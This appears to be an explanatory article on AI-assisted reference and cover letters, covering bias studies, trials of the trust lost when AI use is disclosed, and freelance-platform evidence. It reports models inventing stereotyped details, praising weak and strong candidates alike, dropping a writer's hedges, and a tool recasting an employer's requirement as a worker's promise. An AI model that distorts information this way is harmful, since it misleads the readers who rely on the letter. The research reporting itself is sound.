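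These are only illustrations, but they show why a signer might miss such additions. A manager of two writers probably gave them feedback, and a good student probably listened. Weir would notice a prize that Tomas never won, but she might not notice that the draft had turned "worked alongside two younger students" into mentoring. Coursera does advise referees to check for overstated qualifications and to add details that only they know.

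*Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (2023) found that models fell back on gender stereotypes when they had too little information about a candidate, and that the details they invented in their letters could also be biased.

### Names, gender and race

In the largest experiment on gendered wording, *What's in a Name?* (2024), Kaplan, Palitsky and colleagues collected 1,400 letters from GPT-3.5 in 2023. They put each of 100 traditionally male and 100 traditionally female American names into one-line prompts such as "Write a letter of recommendation for [name] for a research position". A program then counted words in categories that earlier research had linked to bias. Letters for women used more words about other people on five of the six prompts, and more communal or doubt-raising language on four. Words about achievement were more common in letters for men on some prompts and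 in letters for women on others.

The experiment reused each prompt and changed only the name, so it is good evidence that GPT-3.5 responded to names. It is weaker evidence about real letters, because the model had to invent everything beyond a prompt of 11 to 17 words, and a referee's notes would leave it less to invent.

Mao, Glenn and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*, used fuller prompts and the newest model in any of these letter studies, ChatGPT-5.0, in October 2025. They wrote 30 descriptions of a surgeon and a student, and ran each once for "Hannah" and once for "Eric". The letters were about equally long. Hannah's had more auxiliary verbs, words about communication and personal pronouns, but the differences were tiny. A 300-word letter for her had about two extra pronouns and less than one extra word about communication.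 When the researchers called the student "Alex" and changed only the pronouns, all three differences disappeared, but the letters for women now had more words like "dependable" and "loyal".

Chance could explain these differences, which Mao and colleagues call systematic. Apart from words that are gendered by definition, they compared 30 measures in each of two analyses and found four differences. At the usual significance threshold, 60 comparisons would produce about three by chance. With 30 pairs of letters, they could have missed small biases but were unlikely to miss a large one. The improvement on Kaplan and colleagues' results could come from the newer model, the fuller prompts or both.

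*Gender and Racial Bias in AI-Generated Letters of Recommendation*, a paper given at an education research conference in April 2026, varied race as well as gender. It found that ChatGPT's letters for fictional students differed with details as slight as the last name, although the prompts were otherwise identical. Researchers need many letters for each name to attribute such differences to the name, because a model often gives two different answers to the same request. Martinez and colleagues saw this when they asked for two revisions of one letter.

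Letters written by people also contain gender cues. Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, took 8,992 real letters for an anaesthesiology residency and replaced the gendered words, so that every "he" became "she". They then trained models to guess each applicant's sex from the remaining text. The best model was right 68% of the time, and words such as "emotional" and "humanitarian" pointed to women. Always guessing "man" would have scored slightly higher, because 69% of the letters were for men. The researchers put more weight on a measure that counts both sexes equally, and report that their models still beat chance.

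A referee can reduce the risk quite easily. Ronald Rodriguez, the urologist in San Antonio, already leaves identifying details out of his prompts to protect students' privacy and adds them when he edits the draft. If he also writes "the student" instead of "she", the prompt will contain much less that could lead the model to use a stereotype.

### Praise for weak and strong candidates

Kaplan and colleagues had also planned to compare how positive the letters were, but couldn't because almost every letter scored at the top of the scale. The letters in Mao and colleagues' study averaged about 97 on a scale that ends at 99. These results show that a model given no reason to hold back praises nearly everyone to about the same degree. They don't show that AI letters are more positive than human ones, because neither study scored human letters on the same scale.

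*Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Writing Letters of Recommendation* (Snedegar, Pilkerton and colleagues, 2025) is the study that bears most directly on the value of letters. Snedegar told the AAMC that he had hoped to prove AI letters were no better than his own, and had "failed miserably". The team picked seven applicants whom West Virginia University had invited to interview for its family medicine residency. For each applicant, they took two real letters and had GPT-3.5 write a third, using the qualifications the applicant had stressed in a personal statement. Eight faculty members rated the quality of the letters from 1 to 5, without knowing that AI had written any of them. The researchers divided the applicants by the score the programme had given them before interview.

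| Applicants | Human letters | AI letters |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-scoring | 3.63 | 4.13 |
| Lower-scoring | 2.85 | 4.17 |
| Difference | 0.78 | −0.04 |

Stronger applicants had better human-written letters, but their AI-written letters were no better than those of weaker applicants. The same pattern made a detailed letter nearly worthless as testimony in the invented figures.

Seven applicants are far too few to settle the matter, and the programme's scores may already have taken the human letters into account, which would exaggerate the difference in the first column. The raters judged letters, not applicants, and each decided what "quality" meant. Above all, no referee contributed to the AI letters. The model was given only what applicants had said about themselves, so the study tests the kind of letter Weir would get by attaching a CV. It can't show what happens when a referee supplies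 her own observations and ranking.

Readers don't always prefer the AI version. The AAMC mentions a 2024 study at a Canadian hospital in which three programme directors compared 13 human letters with ChatGPT alternatives and preferred the human ones. This study had only three judges and the other had eight, so the results may differ because of the judges' personal tastes.

### What happens to doubts

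A referee's hedges are often the most useful part of a letter. If Weir writes that Tomas "may need some support with theory at first", the committee learns something that general praise would hide. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, studied what happens to such hedges when AI models pass a text along, as in the game of telephone. Each model received the previous version and was told to share the important parts with the next. The researchers ran 100 chains of 100 steps for each text.

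One study used ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight that gave the same facts with different degrees of certainty. On a scale from 0 (very hedged) to 10 (absolutely certain), the texts started between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended near 4.4, so hedged texts became more confident and boastful ones less so. In another study, half of the hedges in a news article disappeared after a single step.

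The researchers then showed people either the originals or the versions that came out of the chains. On a seven-point scale, trust in the hedged text rose from 3.56 to 4.30, and trust in the assertive one rose from 3.19 to 4.36. Readers trusted the text more after the chain had removed its author's doubts, although nobody had gathered new evidence about sweeteners.

Weir writes letters differently. She uses a model once or a few times, can correct the result, and asks for a letter rather than for the important parts of one. Ghafouri and Ferrara say that a single pass may distort very little. Their most relevant finding for her is that hedges disappear early, but they got it with an instruction that invites the model to shorten the text. Röttger and colleagues' finding that AI made writers seem more confident is closer to her case, because their models rewrote each text only once.

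A letter can pass through several models. Tomas may use one for the CV he sends to Weir, she may use another for the draft, and the department may use a third to summarise his file. If each step moves the wording towards moderate confidence, a lukewarm letter and an enthusiastic one will look more alike by the time the committee compares them. Weir can check that the draft includes her one reservation about Tomas, but she has no control over the department's summary.

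### Whether AI-assisted letters predict performance

No published study appears to have measured how well AI-assisted letters predict later performance. Letters predicted it only weakly before AI, so a further drop in accuracy would be hard to detect without a large sample. The effect on selection is also unknown. Education Week reports that Rubin, who discussed the foundry10 survey with the paper, had not studied whether AI letters hurt students' chances of admission.

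Studies of applicants' own essays conflict. Spies and colleagues found no admissions advantage from AI use, while *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports a disadvantage. Neither result applies easily to recommendation letters, since a committee may forgive a busy professor for using AI but hold it against an applicant.

A proper test would record what each signer gave the model and what she changed in the draft, then follow the candidates for years. Bai and colleagues had to wait five or six years to see where economists found jobs, and doctoral students whose referees used ChatGPT in its first full admissions season enrolled only in 2024. A quicker study could ask professors to rank several former students privately and then write a letter for each, using AI for some and not for others. If readers could reconstruct the ranking from the unaided letters but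 not from the AI drafts, the drafting would have removed information that the professors had. The study could also include AI drafts that the professors had checked and corrected, to see how much of that information they restored.

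## Experiments on what happens when AI help is disclosed

Suppose Weir adds a line to her letter saying that she drafted it with AI and checked every statement. The line is honest, but in many experiments people trust a writer less once they learn that AI helped. In the experiments below, this loss of trust, the disclosure penalty, ranges from nothing to about a quarter of the trust the writer would otherwise have had.

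Before ChatGPT, Jakesch and colleagues (2019), in *AI-Mediated Communication*, ran three experiments on whether people would trust Airbnb hosts less if they believed AI had written the hosts' profiles. Participants did mistrust hosts whose profiles were labelled as AI-written or looked it, but only when they thought they were seeing a mixture of AI and human profiles. Admissions readers now face that kind of mixture every winter.

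### People want disclosure and mark it down

Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox* (2026), showed each of 547 adults a short work email or social media post in which someone called JT argued for remote work. The researchers then told each participant either that JT had written it alone, that JT had used an AI tool to refine and present the ideas, or that the tool had written it without JT's oversight. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how trustworthy JT seemed, how far JT seemed to stand by the message (a measure of authenticity), and how likely they were to use the information to form their own opinion.

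| Who wrote it | Medium | Trustworthiness | Authenticity | Willingness to rely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JT alone | Work email | 5.53 | 5.59 | 5.55 |
| JT alone | Social media post | 5.59 | 5.75 | 5.20 |
| JT with AI | Work email | 5.38 | 5.39 | 5.46 |
| JT with AI | Social media post | 4.80 | 5.20 | 4.74 |
| AI alone | Work email | 4.11 | 4.12 | 4.23 |
| AI alone | Social media post | 4.15 | 4.36 | 4.30 |

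AI help lowered JT's trustworthiness rating by 0.79 points, or 14%, on social media. In a work email it lowered the rating by 0.15 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When AI wrote the whole email, the rating fell by 1.42 points, or 26%. A letter that Weir drafts from her notes and checks is closest to the work email JT wrote with AI, while a letter she signs unread is closer to the one AI wrote alone.

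Participants also said that, in general, it is important for people to disclose AI help with writing (an average of 5.40 out of 7). They expected such a disclosure to make little difference to how they viewed a text (4.17, where 4 meant no difference). Sahebi and colleagues call this a disclosure paradox, because people want disclosure and don't expect to hold it against the writer, but do hold it against them in practice.

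The paradox is weaker than it sounds. The general question was about AI that helps a person write, and participants' prediction was about right for work emails but wrong for social media posts. The experiment also didn't compare disclosure with silence, because the researchers told participants who saw JT's unaided text that JT had used no AI. The researchers, rather than JT, always provided this information, so JT got no credit for admitting to using AI. Sahebi and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred the paradox by comparing people's general views with their ratings of JT.

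How much people care about disclosure may also depend on how researchers ask. In *Fears about AI-mediated communication are grounded in different expectations*, Purcell, Dong and colleagues (2023) asked 477 British adults to rate both open and secret use of AI tools that alter text, voices or video. Open use scored 3.41 for acceptability on a five-point scale, and secret use 2.72. In a second study, 765 Americans each rated only one of the two. Open use scored 57 out of 100 and secret use 54, a smaller gap that could be due to chance. People who see the two side by side can hardly avoid noticing that one is secret, but a committee member reading Weir's letter has no second version to compare it with.

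The penalty seems largest for personal messages. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2025), 261 people in Japan rated the author of a text, learned that AI had generated or edited some percentage of it, and rated the author again. The 18 texts ranged from a letter to a friend in hospital to instructions for new equipment. Ratings of trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability generally fell, and fell most for social and interpersonal writing. Sahebi and colleagues cite a similar result from Glikson and Asscher's 2023 study of apologies at work, in which readers found an apology less authentic, and were less willing to forgive the sender, when the sender had used an AI tool.

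Under Nakano and colleagues' scheme, a recommendation would count as persuasive writing, but the persuasive texts they tested were a comment on a news article, a campaign speech and an apology. Their method may also exaggerate the penalty, because participants who give a rating, are told that AI was involved and are asked to rate again may conclude that they ought to change their answer. Participants with more knowledge of AI were more tolerant, and some thought better of the author for using it.

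### Why trust falls

In those experiments, the researchers revealed the AI use, whereas Weir would be revealing her own. *The transparency dilemma* (2025), by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona, reports 13 experiments in which people disclosed their own AI use. More than 5,000 people took part, the tasks ranged from writing and data analysis to artistic work, and trust fell in every experiment. According to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), an article from the university's press office, students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had graded with AI, investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Job applicants who admitted using AI for a cover letter were also trusted less. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory.

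Glessmer (2025), in a blog post about the paper, notes that the students trusted the professor who disclosed using AI less than one who disclosed using a teaching assistant. This suggests that they didn't simply dislike a professor handing over the grading. They also trusted a professor who mentioned no help more than the one who disclosed AI. Glessmer also quotes the finding that people trusted someone who disclosed AI help even less than an AI system doing the same task alone. Schilke and Reimann attribute this to "role ambiguity", meaning that the audience can't tell what the person did and what the machine did.

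Schilke and Reimann's broader explanation is legitimacy, the perception that someone's conduct is proper for the setting. Their *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026) divides it into three perceptions: whether people normally do the job this way (typicality), how much effort and responsibility the person seems to bring to it (commitment), and whether the result seems to reflect that person's own judgment (authenticity).

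*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* reports a study in which 130 Americans imagined an acquaintance in human resources who uses ChatGPT to screen job applicants. The researchers asked the 76 who had concerns about whether this was appropriate to explain them. One objection was that she was "taking the easy route". The answers matched the three perceptions in the paper's theory (typicality, commitment and authenticity), but this is weak evidence for the theory, because the questions had already used phrases such as "common practice" and "doing their job properly". The researchers also used ChatGPT to score the answers, although they checked its work. The paper then reports an experiment in which disclosure made the person's conduct seem less typical, which lowered perceived commitment and authenticity and, in turn, trust. The pattern was the same in a further experiment.

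Readers might therefore worry that Weir took the easy route, or that her opinion of Tomas isn't really her own. She can answer both worries in her letter by giving the ranking and the calibration story. She can't control typicality, which depends on how other referees write.

If people lose trust because AI drafting is unusual, the penalty should shrink as the practice becomes normal, and some American medical faculty already tell reporters without embarrassment how they do it. In *Being honest about using AI*, a University of Arizona essay, Schilke and Reimann say it is unclear whether the penalty will fade. Their results give only limited reason to think it will. Reimann told Ober that trust fell even among people who often used AI themselves, though according to *LLM or Human?* it fell less among people who thought well of the technology.

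### Disclosing compared with being found out

Weir could leave the line out and hope nobody discovers how she wrote the letter. Schilke told Ober that trust falls further when someone else reveals the AI use, for instance after running a detector, than when the user admits it.

*The Disclosure Dilemma* (Long, Oyewole and colleagues, 2025) compared how 1,500 American adults responded to disclosed and undisclosed AI use in December 2024. Each participant saw four social media posts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on subjects such as strep throat and hearing loss. One group saw posts with no mention of AI, and another saw a statement that the agency had used none. Two groups saw a label saying that AI had edited or generated the post. The last group saw unlabelled posts, then learned of supposed news reports that the CDC had been using AI for such posts and had decided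 not to disclose it. All the posts were ordinary CDC material that, as far as the researchers knew, had been made without AI, so any difference between the groups came from what people believed.

Early disclosure lowered the credibility of the message by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. It didn't clearly harm the CDC's own credibility, nor did it make the agency seem significantly more transparent than silence did. Readers rated the CDC 0.50 points less trustworthy when its AI use was exposed late than when it was disclosed early. Saying that AI had "edited" the message worked no better than saying AI had "generated" it. Denying AI use worked no better than leaving it unmentioned, presumably because few readers had suspected it.

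People who saw an early disclosure also learned less from the posts. Their odds of answering a question correctly were 17% lower (a logistic regression coefficient of −0.19), which Long and colleagues incorrectly describe as a loss of 17% of the information. Participants answered about 79% of the questions correctly overall, so the drop was from roughly 79% to 76%. The loss is small, but it suggests that a label can distract readers from what a text says.

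The late group learned at the same time that the CDC had used AI and that it had chosen to hide this. A referee who never thought to mention AI might be judged less harshly than one who decided to conceal it. If a department asked Weir outright and she denied it, she would presumably be judged more harshly than either.

Disclosing AI help lowered people's opinion of the message, while being found out lowered their opinion of the source. In a reference, the message is about Tomas and the source is Weir. If the CDC results carry over, Weir would protect her reputation by disclosing, but the letter would then help Tomas less. If she kept quiet, Tomas would get the full benefit of the letter and she would bear most of the risk. Even a scrupulous referee may feel that she has no right to reduce a student's chances for the sake of her own honesty, particularly if the other applicants' referees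 are saying nothing.

### Experiments with little or no penalty

The best contrary evidence comes from experiments in which trusting someone cost money. *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* (Purcell, Jakesch and colleagues, 2025) reports two trust-game studies with 1,637 participants in all. Player B writes a message asking for trust. Player A reads it and decides how many of ten points, each worth ten cents, to send. The researchers triple whatever A sends, and B decides how much to return. Half of the writers had a tool based on GPT-3.5 that suggested text as they typed.

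In the first study, 602 readers each saw one message. Some knew that the writer had the AI tool, some knew that the writer didn't, and the rest knew only that the writer might have had it. The three groups sent writers similar numbers of points. The data on points sent were four times as likely under a model with no difference between the groups as under one with a difference, and the data on how much readers said they trusted the writer were 37 times as likely. In the second study, 493 readers each saw eight messages. They sent slightly fewer points to writers with the tool, whether or not they knew who had it, so the small loss seems to have come from the wording and not from disclosure. Writers with the tool also finished sooner, so they earned more trust per minute of writing.

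These results show that a disclosure penalty isn't inevitable. They are less reassuring for Weir, because the readers who received no disclosure already knew that AI was possible. Disclosure may do little harm when it confirms what people suspect, and more when it surprises them. The writers were also strangers asking for a few points. Nobody expected them to have worked hard on their messages, which described only themselves. Purcell and colleagues found signs that readers sent less when AI had produced more of the message, but this is tentative because most writers had used the tool for almost everything or almost nothing.

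A German experiment also found no penalty, partly because many people missed the disclosure. In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, König, Podszun and colleagues (2026) gave 774 adults a short ChatGPT text about nutrition. For half of them, a sentence directly below the text said ChatGPT had written it. The sentence had no significant effect on trust, interest or willingness to act on the advice, but only 41.5% of those who saw it could later say that the text had named AI as its source. Even in Sahebi and colleagues' experiment, where the researchers told people about the AI directly, 18.4% of those assigned to AI-assisted text failed a question about who had written it, and nearly all of them said a human had. A committee member skimming a few hundred files could easily miss a line at the foot of Weir's letter.

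Disclosure seems to have helped with research abstracts. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) summarises an experiment by Akpinar and colleagues. Readers found abstracts written by people and edited by AI the clearest, and ranked those written entirely by AI last for both quality and trust. Disclosure also settled their suspicions about where the text came from and made it seem more trustworthy. If admissions readers already suspect every fluent letter, a plain statement from Weir could help in the same way.

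The dates are not good evidence that the penalty is disappearing. König and colleagues published in October 2026, but they generated their texts in September 2024. The experiments also differ in so many ways that nobody can separate the effect of time from the effect of subject. Readers seem to penalise AI least when they want information or are making a small bargain with a stranger, and most when they want signs of personal feeling. Weir's letter contains information about Tomas, but readers also look in it for signs of how strongly she feels about him.

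### What readers think a disclosure reveals

Interviews in *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, a November 2026 study, suggest what readers want to learn from a disclosure. The researchers asked 13 teachers, four administrators and one student in Punjab, Pakistan, whether a teacher who had used AI to draft feedback on a weak essay, and had then edited it, should tell the student.

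The teachers disagreed about disclosing AI help because they expected different reactions. One would always tell students, since they recognised AI text anyway. Another expected students to treat the feedback as entirely machine-made and useless, and a third thought they would conclude that the teacher didn't work hard. One teacher was comfortable disclosing AI help with assessment but not with welcome notes or personal remarks, which were meant to show care.

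The student accepted AI wording if it conveyed the teacher's own reading of the work, but not feedback the teacher had pasted in without reading. Discovering undisclosed AI use would be a reason to go to someone else for help. The researchers conclude that people treat a disclosure as a statement about whether the teacher reviewed the work. A note of what the teacher checked and changed shows that review, which a bare label hides.

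This is appealing, but it rests on one student, and the researchers call for experiments to test it. Some experiments so far are discouraging. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell even when the disclosure said that AI had only proofread the text or that a human had reviewed the output. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared news articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed account of how the newsroom had used AI. Only the detailed account lowered trust, though just 40 readers took part. However, Long and colleagues cite a study by Altay and Gilardi in which people marked down headlines labelled as AI-generated because they assumed that no human had been involved. This effect disappeared when the researchers explained that AI had played only a limited part.

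These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies made different comparisons. Schilke and Reimann compared a reassuring disclosure with no disclosure, and the disclosure did worse. The teachers' study suggests that a reassuring disclosure would do better than a bare "AI was used". The readers also differ. A news reader may find a long account of how an article was produced tiresome, whereas an admissions reader would want to know whether the referee remembers the calibration error. If Weir discloses anything, it is probably worth adding a sentence saying that the observations and the ranking are hers, even if that doesn't fully make up for mentioning AI.

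### Why silence pays

Whatever Weir owes her reader, she can work out which choice is likely to cost less. Suppose disclosure costs *D* points of the reader's confidence, exposure would cost *E* points, and the chance of exposure is *p*. Silence has the lower expected cost when

*p* × *E* < *D*

If disclosing AI help lowers a letter's score by 2 points and the chance of being found out is one in a hundred, exposure would have to lower scores by more than 200 points before disclosure became the less damaging choice. No single letter can lose that much on a 100-point scale. A professor who writes to the same department every year could lose it over time, for example if the department took 10 points off each of her next twenty-odd letters. But neither readers nor detectors can reliably identify a single AI-assisted letter, so the chance of exposure is low unless someone calls and asks.

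The faculty in Snedegar and colleagues' study preferred the AI letters when they didn't know about the AI. A referee who doesn't disclose AI help may therefore benefit from the smoother text and also avoid the penalty for disclosing it.

People seem to understand the incentive to hide AI use. Sahebi and colleagues cite research on "shadow adoption", in which employees hide their use of AI because they fear that managers will question their effort or competence. They also warn of free-riding, where people want others to disclose but don't do so themselves. Most people are readers at some times and writers at others, and Fang and colleagues found that readers think disclosure is necessary more often than writers do. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* cites a survey of 777 researchers in which the likely reasons for non-disclosure included believing that one's own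 use was acceptable and feeling that AI use had become normal.

When people lose less by staying silent, those who disclose are mostly the ones who feel obliged to. Schilke and Reimann point out that the penalty then falls on those who comply, even if their work is as good as anyone's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that referees write 100 letters without AI, draft 60 with AI and check them, and draft 40 with AI and sign them unread. Half of the careful AI users disclose, but only one in ten of the careless ones do.

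| | Letters with a disclosure | Letters without one |
|---|---|---|
| Written without AI | 0 | 100 |
| Drafted with AI and checked | 30 | 30 |
| Drafted with AI and signed unread | 4 | 36 |
| Share signed unread | 12% | 22% |

A committee that distrusted the disclosed letters would be marking down the safer group, but only if AI use is common. If one letter in eight involved AI, as in the estimate for the Connecticut residency programme, there would be 700 unaided letters beside the same 100 AI drafts. About 5% of the letters without a disclosure would then be unread, compared with 12% of the disclosed ones, so a reader would have some reason to be warier of a disclosed letter. But in both cases more than half of the undisclosed AI drafts are unread, so distrusting disclosed letters penalises the AI users who are most likely to have checked their work.

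Readers who understood this might start to reward disclosure, but that wouldn't last either. Anybody can type "I checked every statement", so careless signers would add it once it helped their letters. The sentence would stay informative only if committees sometimes rang referees to ask about a detail in the letter.

### What these experiments can't show about references

There appears to be no published experiment in which people read a reference, learn that the referee used AI and then judge the candidate. Snedegar and colleagues did not tell their raters which letters AI had written, and the physicians who tried to spot ChatGPT's promotion letters were not told either. The nearest case may be a 2021 study by Tong and colleagues, cited by Sahebi and colleagues, in which employees thought less of feedback on their performance when they learned that AI had generated it. Like a reference,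 the feedback assessed a person, but that person was also its reader.

JT, the CDC and the players in the trust game spoke for themselves, so a loss of trust fell on whoever had used the AI, but a reference is about someone else. *LLM or Human?* describes a study by Rae in which disclosure did not change how much people trusted the quality of a text, but made its creator seem less qualified and less hard-working. If admissions readers reacted that way, Weir's standing might suffer a little and Tomas's chances hardly at all. But some readers intend to penalise both, as the orthopaedic chair Jonathan Braman said he probably would.

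Most participants also knew nothing about the writer beyond a few lines of text. A department that has taken five of Weir's students and found her descriptions accurate has much better evidence about her than a note disclosing AI use. But if the department discovered that she had been hiding her use of AI, that history could make things worse, because it would have to question the five earlier letters too.

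Rating JT has no consequences for a participant, and even the trust game put only a dollar or so at risk. An admissions reader has to choose between applicants for a fixed number of places, so the size of a penalty matters less than how close the candidates are. If nearly every recommender ranks the applicant in the top third, a loss as small as the 0.15 points in JT's work email could decide between two applicants, though a publication or a good interview could also easily outweigh it.

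The experiments usually presented disclosure as one person's unusual admission. If half the letters in an admissions pile carried a line like Weir's, it would no longer distinguish her from the other referees. Many of the readers would be professors who also write letters, and a committee member who used the same tool to write six letters last week may not react to Weir's line as a survey participant reacted to JT.

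## Evidence from a hiring platform

Freelancer.com is an online marketplace for short remote jobs such as building a website. Unlike the participants in those experiments, its employers pay real money to people they have never met. Workers apply with a price and a short cover letter, and the employer may message some of them privately before hiring one. In Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin says that employers get around 60 applications within a few minutes, so any information beyond the price is valuable.

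In April 2023 the platform introduced, without warning, a button that writes a cover letter from the job description and the worker's profile. Only workers on certain paid plans had it, and employers couldn't see who had access or which letters the tool had written. The platform recorded each use, along with whom employers contacted, whom they hired and how the job went. Researchers could use these records to identify letters written with the tool, whereas Hawthorne and colleagues had to use a detector on the recommendation letters they studied.

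### What happened to well-tailored letters

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) studied 5.8 million letters for about 114,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing between January and September 2023. They scored how closely each letter was tailored to the job, from 0 (no overlap) to 1, by comparing its words with those in the job post and giving rarer words more weight. Before the tool arrived, a letter one standard deviation more tailored than another had a 17% better chance of winning the job.

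Repeating the employer's requests raises a letter's score. One employer wanted a scrolling section for a website, hoped to control it through a particular page-building program, and said it had to work on a demonstration site. A letter written with the tool repeated all of this and scored 0.54, compared with an average of about 0.11 before the launch. The letter also included the sentence "This method works on the demo site", which presented the employer's requirement as an assurance from the worker.

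To isolate the tool's effect, Cui and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in tailoring among 3,853 workers who had access after the launch with the change among 14,395 who did not. Anything that affected both groups equally cancels out, so they attributed the remaining difference to the tool. The main difficulty is that OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month earlier, and the workers with access to the tool were much more active on the site, so they may have responded to GPT-4 differently. The researchers allowed for this, but had to assume that GPT-4's effect had levelled off by the time the tool appeared.

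Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations. Access to it raised tailoring by only 0.16, averaged over all letters from workers with access, because they wrote most of those letters without the tool. Workers whose earlier letters were the least tailored gained the most. Access may also have increased callbacks (private messages from employers) by about 5%, but that result did not hold when Cui and colleagues relaxed their assumptions.

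After the launch, the link between tailoring a letter and getting a callback weakened by 52%, and tailoring no longer predicted who got the job. The link weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for the rest. Workers who wrote their own letters therefore seem to have lost part of the benefit of writing them well, much as unaided referees did in the invented figures for detailed letters. The 36% may overstate their loss, since some of those letters presumably came from ChatGPT. The 52% comes from comparing letters before and after the launch, so it may reflect the general spread of AI as well as the platform's tool.

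Employers reacted within a month. Those who had hired on the platform before gave tailoring 51% less weight, and those who had not gave it 29% less. Few employers hired often enough to learn from their own mistakes. Cui and colleagues suggest that employers had heard about AI or noticed how many polished letters they were getting, and that experienced employers could compare these letters with earlier ones. Zhu and Molnar's participants, by contrast, judged unlabelled emails as if people had written them. Readers may be more suspicious when choosing among dozens of letters with money at stake than when answering a survey.

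Employers instead gave more weight to reputation, a score the platform calculates from a worker's past jobs and reviews. The link between reputation and callbacks grew 22% stronger, but the link with job offers did not change significantly, perhaps because employers had by then exchanged messages with the worker and had better information.

Workers sent more than three quarters of the tool's letters within a minute of clicking the button, which left little time to check them. An extra 3.2 minutes from the same worker was associated with a 0.29 percentage point higher chance of winning the job, which is large compared with the average chance of 0.44%. But workers may spend longer on applications for jobs that suit them, so this doesn't prove that editing helped.

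Even so, Cui and colleagues found no change in how many jobs employers filled, how many of those jobs workers completed, or how much workers asked for and earned. Tailoring had explained only a tiny part of employers' choices, and employers could still consult reviews. The data also end about five months after the launch.

### Whether good letters still meant good work

These results show that employers stopped relying on tailored letters, but not whether they were right to. Cui and colleagues compared the letters with employers' choices, not with the quality of the work.

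Galdin and Silbert made that second comparison. They collected 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. A language model scored the letters on nine questions, such as whether the worker had read the job description and understood the task. A letter that was nearly identical to another by the same worker got no credit for being tailored. In the table, "better" means one standard deviation better.

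| What Galdin and Silbert measured | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Price cut that would help a worker as much as a better letter | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Price cut that would help a worker as much as a better reputation | $27.96 | $46.24 |
| Increase in the chance of a five-star finish that went with a better letter | About 5 percentage points | None |

The last row covers only hired workers, 8,185 before ChatGPT and 1,659 afterwards. The later group is still large enough to rule out a link as strong as the one before ChatGPT.

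Before ChatGPT, workers spent an average of a minute and a half reading the job description and writing the letter. Those who spent longer wrote better letters and were more likely to finish the job with five stars. In 2024, as before, doubling the time spent went with an increase of about three percentage points in the chance of a five-star finish. But employers could no longer tell from the letter how much care a worker had taken, and among letters written with the AI tool, those that took longer tended to score lower.

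Before ChatGPT, a one-standard-deviation improvement in how well a letter engaged with the job helped an applicant as much as cutting their price by $27. The same improvement in general qualities such as clear English was worth a cut of less than $7. ChatGPT was damaging because it could imitate engagement with the job as well as produce clear English.

The two papers' findings seem to conflict on whether AI makes letters more alike. In Cui and colleagues' data, the weakest writers gained most, which should narrow the differences between letters. Galdin and Silbert found that scores became more spread out, with the standard deviation rising from 3.0 to 4.6 on an 18-point scale. Both findings can be true because some workers used AI and others didn't. Employers could still tell a good letter from a bad one, but they could no longer learn much about the worker from the difference.

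The two studies also differ on reputation. It mattered more for hiring in Galdin and Silbert's data, but in Cui and colleagues' data it mattered more only for callbacks. One reason may be that Cui and colleagues compared applications by the same worker, whose reputation changes slowly, while Galdin and Silbert compared different workers. Galdin and Silbert's later figures also date from a year or so after the launch, so employers had had longer to adjust.

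### A simulated market without letters

Galdin and Silbert used a model to estimate who would have got the jobs if letters had kept their value, which neither set of measurements shows. The model represents the market before ChatGPT, and in it abler workers find it easier to put effort into a letter. They then simulated the same market with letters that carried no information, so employers had to choose by price and visible characteristics such as reputation and country.

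In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth by ability 19% less often and those from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%. Employers were no worse off overall, because they paid less for the weaker workers they hired. Workers who were both able and expensive lost most, and their chances of being hired fell by 24%. More able workers tended to need higher pay, so they did badly once employers chose mainly by price. Reputation and the other visible characteristics were little help, since they accounted for only about 3% of the differences in ability.

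These figures depend on the model's definition of ability. Galdin and Silbert could not observe ability, so they inferred it mainly from how much effort workers put into their letters. Their estimates do predict five-star ratings, but so does effort alone. The simulation also removes all the information in letters, whereas real employers in 2024 would still have given up almost $15 for a better letter.

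The fall in wages is therefore compatible with Cui and colleagues' finding that wages did not change in the first few months. In Galdin and Silbert's records, the average winning price fell from $113 to $108. But applications per job rose from 29 to 63 over the same period, and that extra competition could have lowered prices even if letters had stayed informative.

### Telling experts from novices

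Freelancer.com's records don't show what a worker knew before taking a job. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) avoided this problem in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* by recruiting 343 people whose experience they already knew. Each wrote pitches as a job candidate or an entrepreneur, in a field they had worked in and one they hadn't. They wrote every pitch without help, then could rewrite it with ChatGPT. About 800 evaluators with experience in hiring or investing then estimated how likely each writer was to have worked in the field.

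ChatGPT made it harder for the evaluators to tell which writers were experts, increasing their errors by 4% to 9%, depending on the measure. They gave the ChatGPT pitches slightly higher marks, but put the average chance that the writer was an expert at 45% with or without ChatGPT. Unlike employers on Freelancer.com, the evaluators knew which pitches involved ChatGPT, because the researchers had told them. ChatGPT also raised the amount they were willing to pay for a background check or market research by about $2, from $37.

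The evaluators' average squared error, where 0 is perfect, rose only from 0.30 to 0.31, a difference that could be due to chance. They were inaccurate to begin with, since answering "50%" every time would have scored 0.25.

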